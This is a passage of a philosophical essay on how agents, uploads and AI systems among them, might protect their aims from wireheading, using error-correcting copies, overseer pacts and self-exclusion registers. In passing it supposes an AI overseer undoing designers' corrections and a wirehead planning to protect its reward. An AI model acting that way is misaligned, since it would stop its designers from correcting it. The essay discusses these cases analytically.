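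An agent acting alone would therefore do better with something like the naltrexone implant, which removes the reward and works without supervision. A similar blocker for wireheading would have to stop extreme stimulation without dulling the pleasure of dinner or a friend's company. Nobody has built one, and an agent able to install it might also be able to remove it.

### Copies that correct each other

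An agent that runs on a computer could protect its aims from accidental damage by storing several copies of them. Suppose it keeps three copies of each bit (a 0 or a 1), compares them regularly, and corrects any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping between checks, the majority will be wrong in about three checks per million. With five copies, it will be wrong in about one check per 100 million. Each extra pair of copies makes an error far less likely.

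Bostrom expects such methods to reduce copying errors to negligible levels. He adds that designers could encrypt the control system of a self-copying machine so that almost any random change would destroy the machine rather than give it new behaviour. Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, thinks AI systems would guard their aims more carefully than most people do, partly because they could store those aims digitally with error correction. In today's language models, though, the same parameters hold both aims and knowledge, so training that adds to one can change the other.

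Error correction also can't stop an agent from deliberately changing its aims, since the agent can edit all five copies at once. It doesn't keep the meaning of the stored words from changing either. A medical AI system might keep the aim "cure patients" intact while it learned more about medicine and suffering. If it came to believe that a blissful patient with an implant was cured, it would start giving patients implants, and no check would find an error in the stored aim.

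Bostrom points out that growing up, acquiring new abilities and meeting new ideas can change what an agent wants in ways nobody can fully predict. To prevent such changes, a society might have to ban all individual experimentation and enhancement. He calls the result a "fossilized world" and thinks it would be undesirable in itself.

### A safety pact, step by step

Bostrom suggests another protection in a footnote, which he calls a safety pact. Before changing itself, an agent gives others that it trusts the power to undo the change if they believe it would not have approved of the result beforehand. An upload could appoint a copy of itself. Suppose the doctor from the earlier examples is now an upload and is curious about the pleasure device. Her pact might work like this:

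1. She saves a full backup of her mind and makes a copy to act as overseer. She writes down which changes she would accept, such as knowing what the device feels like, and which she wouldn't, such as caring less about her patients.
2. She and the copy separately answer 200 questions about what they would give up for what. They disagree on 6, which gives an idea of how much her answers vary by chance.
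3. She hands the copy sole control of the device and the backup, and tells it to ignore any later request to call off the pact.
4. She uses the device for an hour. The copy, which never tries it, switches it off and waits a day for the after-effects to fade.
5. Both answer the questions again. They now disagree on 40, and in most of those the doctor puts time on the device ahead of her patients.
6. The copy decides that she would not have approved of this and restores her from the backup. If they had disagreed on only about 6 answers, it would have left her as she was.

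The restored doctor remembers nothing of the trial and is as curious as she was before it, so the pact should also limit how many times she can try.

The copy has to decide how much change is too much, and it could fail to stop a series of small changes. Suppose each session reduces the weight she gives her patients by 4 per cent, and the copy steps in only at 5 per cent. If it always compares her with how she was before the latest session, it will never object, even though after 20 sessions she will give her patients 44 per cent of the original weight. Comparing her with the first backup every time would avoid this, but over the years the copy would also count everything she had learned from her work as damage.

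A person with an ordinary brain has no backup, so an overseer could only remove the implant and hope that her old aims returned. The closest thing to such an overseer in use today is probably BetStop's "support person". The register notifies this person if someone tries to cancel a ban early, but the support person can't prevent it. Eccles reports that people with a support person more often choose a lifetime ban (70 per cent, against 56 per cent of those without one), though that may only mean that more determined people name one. About nine in ten users haven't named anyone. Of those who knew they could but chose not to, 45 per cent considered their gambling private and 30 per cent were embarrassed to ask, so people might find it easier to ask a copy of themselves.

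### When the overseer is the problem

If the copy goes on living, it changes too, and after a century it may have moved further from the doctor's original aims than she has. She could keep it paused and wake it only for tests, but then it would know nothing that had happened since. Schelling imagines a smoker who arranges to pay a penalty if anyone catches him smoking, and then learns that he is terminally ill, or that someone has developed harmless tobacco. A newly woken copy would hold him to the old rule until someone told it the news. The copy would have to learn about such changes before it could judge, and its aims would be more likely to drift the more it had to learn.

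A copy also shares the doctor's weaknesses. If an hour of bliss gives her a persuasive argument for continuing, she will know how to present it to a copy of herself. A friend with a different temperament might be harder to persuade. But Schelling, discussing people who ask for help in dying, warns that anyone close enough to ask is likely to have a selfish interest in the outcome. The doctor's husband may want her back for his own reasons, and her business partner may want the more cheerful version of her.

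### Which doctor should the copy believe?

In the essay *Ulysses Unbound* (not Elster's book of the same title), Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. That question is harder to answer under the pact than it was at sea, because the altered doctor may be calm, articulate and sincere. She can say that she has learned something the copy doesn't know, that she no longer wants to go back, and that restoring her would be close to killing her.

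Schelling's example is Captain Ahab, in an early film of *Moby Dick*. Sailors hold Ahab down, despite his begging, while the ship's blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Afterwards he bears them no grudge. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, since he would thank the sailors himself. Then he wondered what his thanks would prove, since it is easy to be brave when you aren't about to be burned.

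Gratitude is even less useful in the doctor's case, because she will thank the copy whether it saves her from the device by restoring her or leaves her alone.

In a footnote, Schelling reports Elster's suggestion that the authentic self is the one that plans ahead, because usually only one of the two selves takes steps to restrain the other. This fits a gambler who registers on Monday and looks for a loophole on Saturday night. It fits wireheading less well because, if Ring and Orseau are right, a capable wirehead might plan carefully to protect its source of reward, and it would then pass Elster's test as easily as the doctor would.

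Schelling considers a patient who can't have an anaesthetic and signs a request that the surgeons continue whatever he says during the operation. Schelling expects them to honour it. The pain will end, and the man who signed will be back in charge and grateful. The doctor also signed in advance, and restoring her would bring back the woman who signed. But the altered doctor isn't in pain and might be happy for a thousand years if left alone, so anyone who overrides her can't claim to be sparing her something she minds.

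The philosopher L. A. Paul explains why neither doctor is an ideal judge. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Having a child may be one. Her imaginary example is becoming a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they love it, but they are vampires now, so their enthusiasm may come from their new tastes. Paul argues that you can't rationally base the choice on what your new life would be like, because you can't know that in advance, so you can base it only on whether you want to find out.

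The doctor doesn't know what the device is like until after the hour, and by then she may no longer judge by the aims she had before. If nobody could understand the device without trying it, and trying it changed people's aims, then nobody could refuse it with both full knowledge and their original values.

However, the doctor's main reason for refusing is that her patients would go untreated, and she doesn't need to try the device to know that. Paul's problem is much more serious for someone who wants whichever life would feel best, but that person would probably accept anyway. A more careful trial might also preserve the memory of the pleasure but remove any craving it left behind. This is conceivable because wanting and liking are separable enough in the brain, though nobody knows how to do it.

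After a short trial, there is a fair case for siding with the earlier doctor. The altered doctor exists only because the earlier one agreed to an hour on condition that the copy could undo it, and restoring the earlier one would erase about a day of the altered one's life. This argument weakens with time. After thirty years, restoration would erase thirty years of someone's life, and the earlier agreement would be a weak justification. Bostrom limits the copy's authority to a set interval, which seems right.

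### Room to change one's mind

A pact strict enough to catch every unwelcome change would also catch many welcome ones. People who become parents often care less about their careers than they expected to, and an overseer who compared their stated priorities before and after might conclude that parenthood had corrupted their values. An AI system's overseer might likewise undo corrections made by the system's designers.

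One way to leave room for improvement is to judge how the change came about. The altered doctor could explain her new view to the unaltered copy without letting it use the device. If her reasons persuaded the copy, the change could stand. An argument that people in pain deserve more of her time than she had thought might well pass, but "you have to try it" would not. The test would wrongly reject anything that people can learn only by experience, probably including some of what they learn by becoming parents. It would also fail if the doctor were good at manipulating the copy, so it might be better to use several judges who had never met her.

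Overseers can be worth having even if they make mistakes. The earlier agent had about an even chance of keeping its aims through 69 changes to itself, at a 1 per cent risk per change. If an overseer caught and reversed nine in ten corruptions, the risk per change would fall to 0.1 per cent and the agent's chance of keeping its aims would rise to about 93 per cent. After 5,000 changes, however, that chance would be less than 1 per cent. The pact lets the agent make about ten times as many changes for the same overall risk. That may be enough for a human lifetime, but it is not nearly enough for an agent that lives for ever.

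Schelling asks how many later selves have to endorse a request before it counts, and a similar test could provide a way out of the pact. The doctor might write in that she can end it by asking three times, a year apart, each time after a month away from the device. This would let her act on a settled change of mind but not on a passing craving.

### When does a pact become an enforced norm?

The doctor's copy monitors her and controls her access to the device, much as the enforcers of a ban would, so on a strict reading she has set up enforcement on a very small scale. On that reading, only protections that work without anyone else, such as a blocker or error-corrected aims, are compatible with refusal without enforced norms. But those protections are the least effective against an agent's own change of mind.

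The strict reading, though, misses the difference between asking to be excluded and being excluded at someone else's request. *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* (Meyer, 2025) describes a register that takes requests from gamblers, relatives and gambling companies. Gamblers themselves made 96.8 per cent of the about 304,000 requests in 2024. Operators turn people away in the same way whoever made the request. The effects may be similar too. *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* summarises research in which self-exclusion and forced exclusion were associated with similar reductions in gambling. Yet most people would say that a woman had refused to gamble if she requested the ban herself, but not if her brother did.

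So it matters who asked for the rule. A pact is an agent's own refusal if the agent chose it freely, understood it, and can leave by a route it accepted in advance. These conditions can fail one at a time. Suppose ten friends each give the other nine control over their access to the device, and anyone can leave with a year's notice. They are binding themselves, even though each is watching the rest. Then employers start to prefer people who have signed, and an eleventh person joins to get a job. Later the friends have children and enrol them at birth, and for the children the pact is a rule that other people enforce.

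Schelling takes the second stage seriously. He is most drawn to the objection that, if people could bind themselves by law, others could coerce them into "voluntary" promises. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to sterilisation. Milder pressure is common. In interviews for *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, some Swedish gamblers said they had excluded themselves partly to prove to others that they were willing to quit. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reports that when Australian researchers asked people why they had complied with a ban covering several venues, the main reason was fear of embarrassment if caught.

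Elster came to think that whole societies rarely bind themselves. In *Ulysses Unbound* he quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". He considers this too stark but close to the truth, and notes that Ulysses had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people alive today. In a population that didn't age, the signatories would still be alive to consult, but a woman who signed at thirty might feel at a thousand that a different person had signed.

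Even a freely chosen pact may need legal enforcement. Schelling points out that a promise to oneself has no legal force, and that the recipient of a promise can always release whoever made it. A clinic that agreed to keep a patient away from the device would therefore have to let her go as soon as she asked. BetStop works as well as it does because the law requires nearly 200 betting companies to check the register, and Swedish gamblers get round their register by using sites the law doesn't cover. A government could enforce such pacts without forbidding anyone else to wirehead. Schelling thinks the dangers are smallest when long-term renunciations don't depend on the government, but without government enforcement the doctor would have to rely on her copy's promise.

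Pacts could therefore help agents who want to keep refusing do so for much longer, without a general ban. But they don't help people who never sign. In Sweden, 9 per cent of recent gamblers had ever excluded themselves from gambling, and in Australia only a third of recent bettors had heard of the self-exclusion register. People who expect always to refuse the implant may see no need for a pact, and those who hope to accept it one day have no reason to want one.
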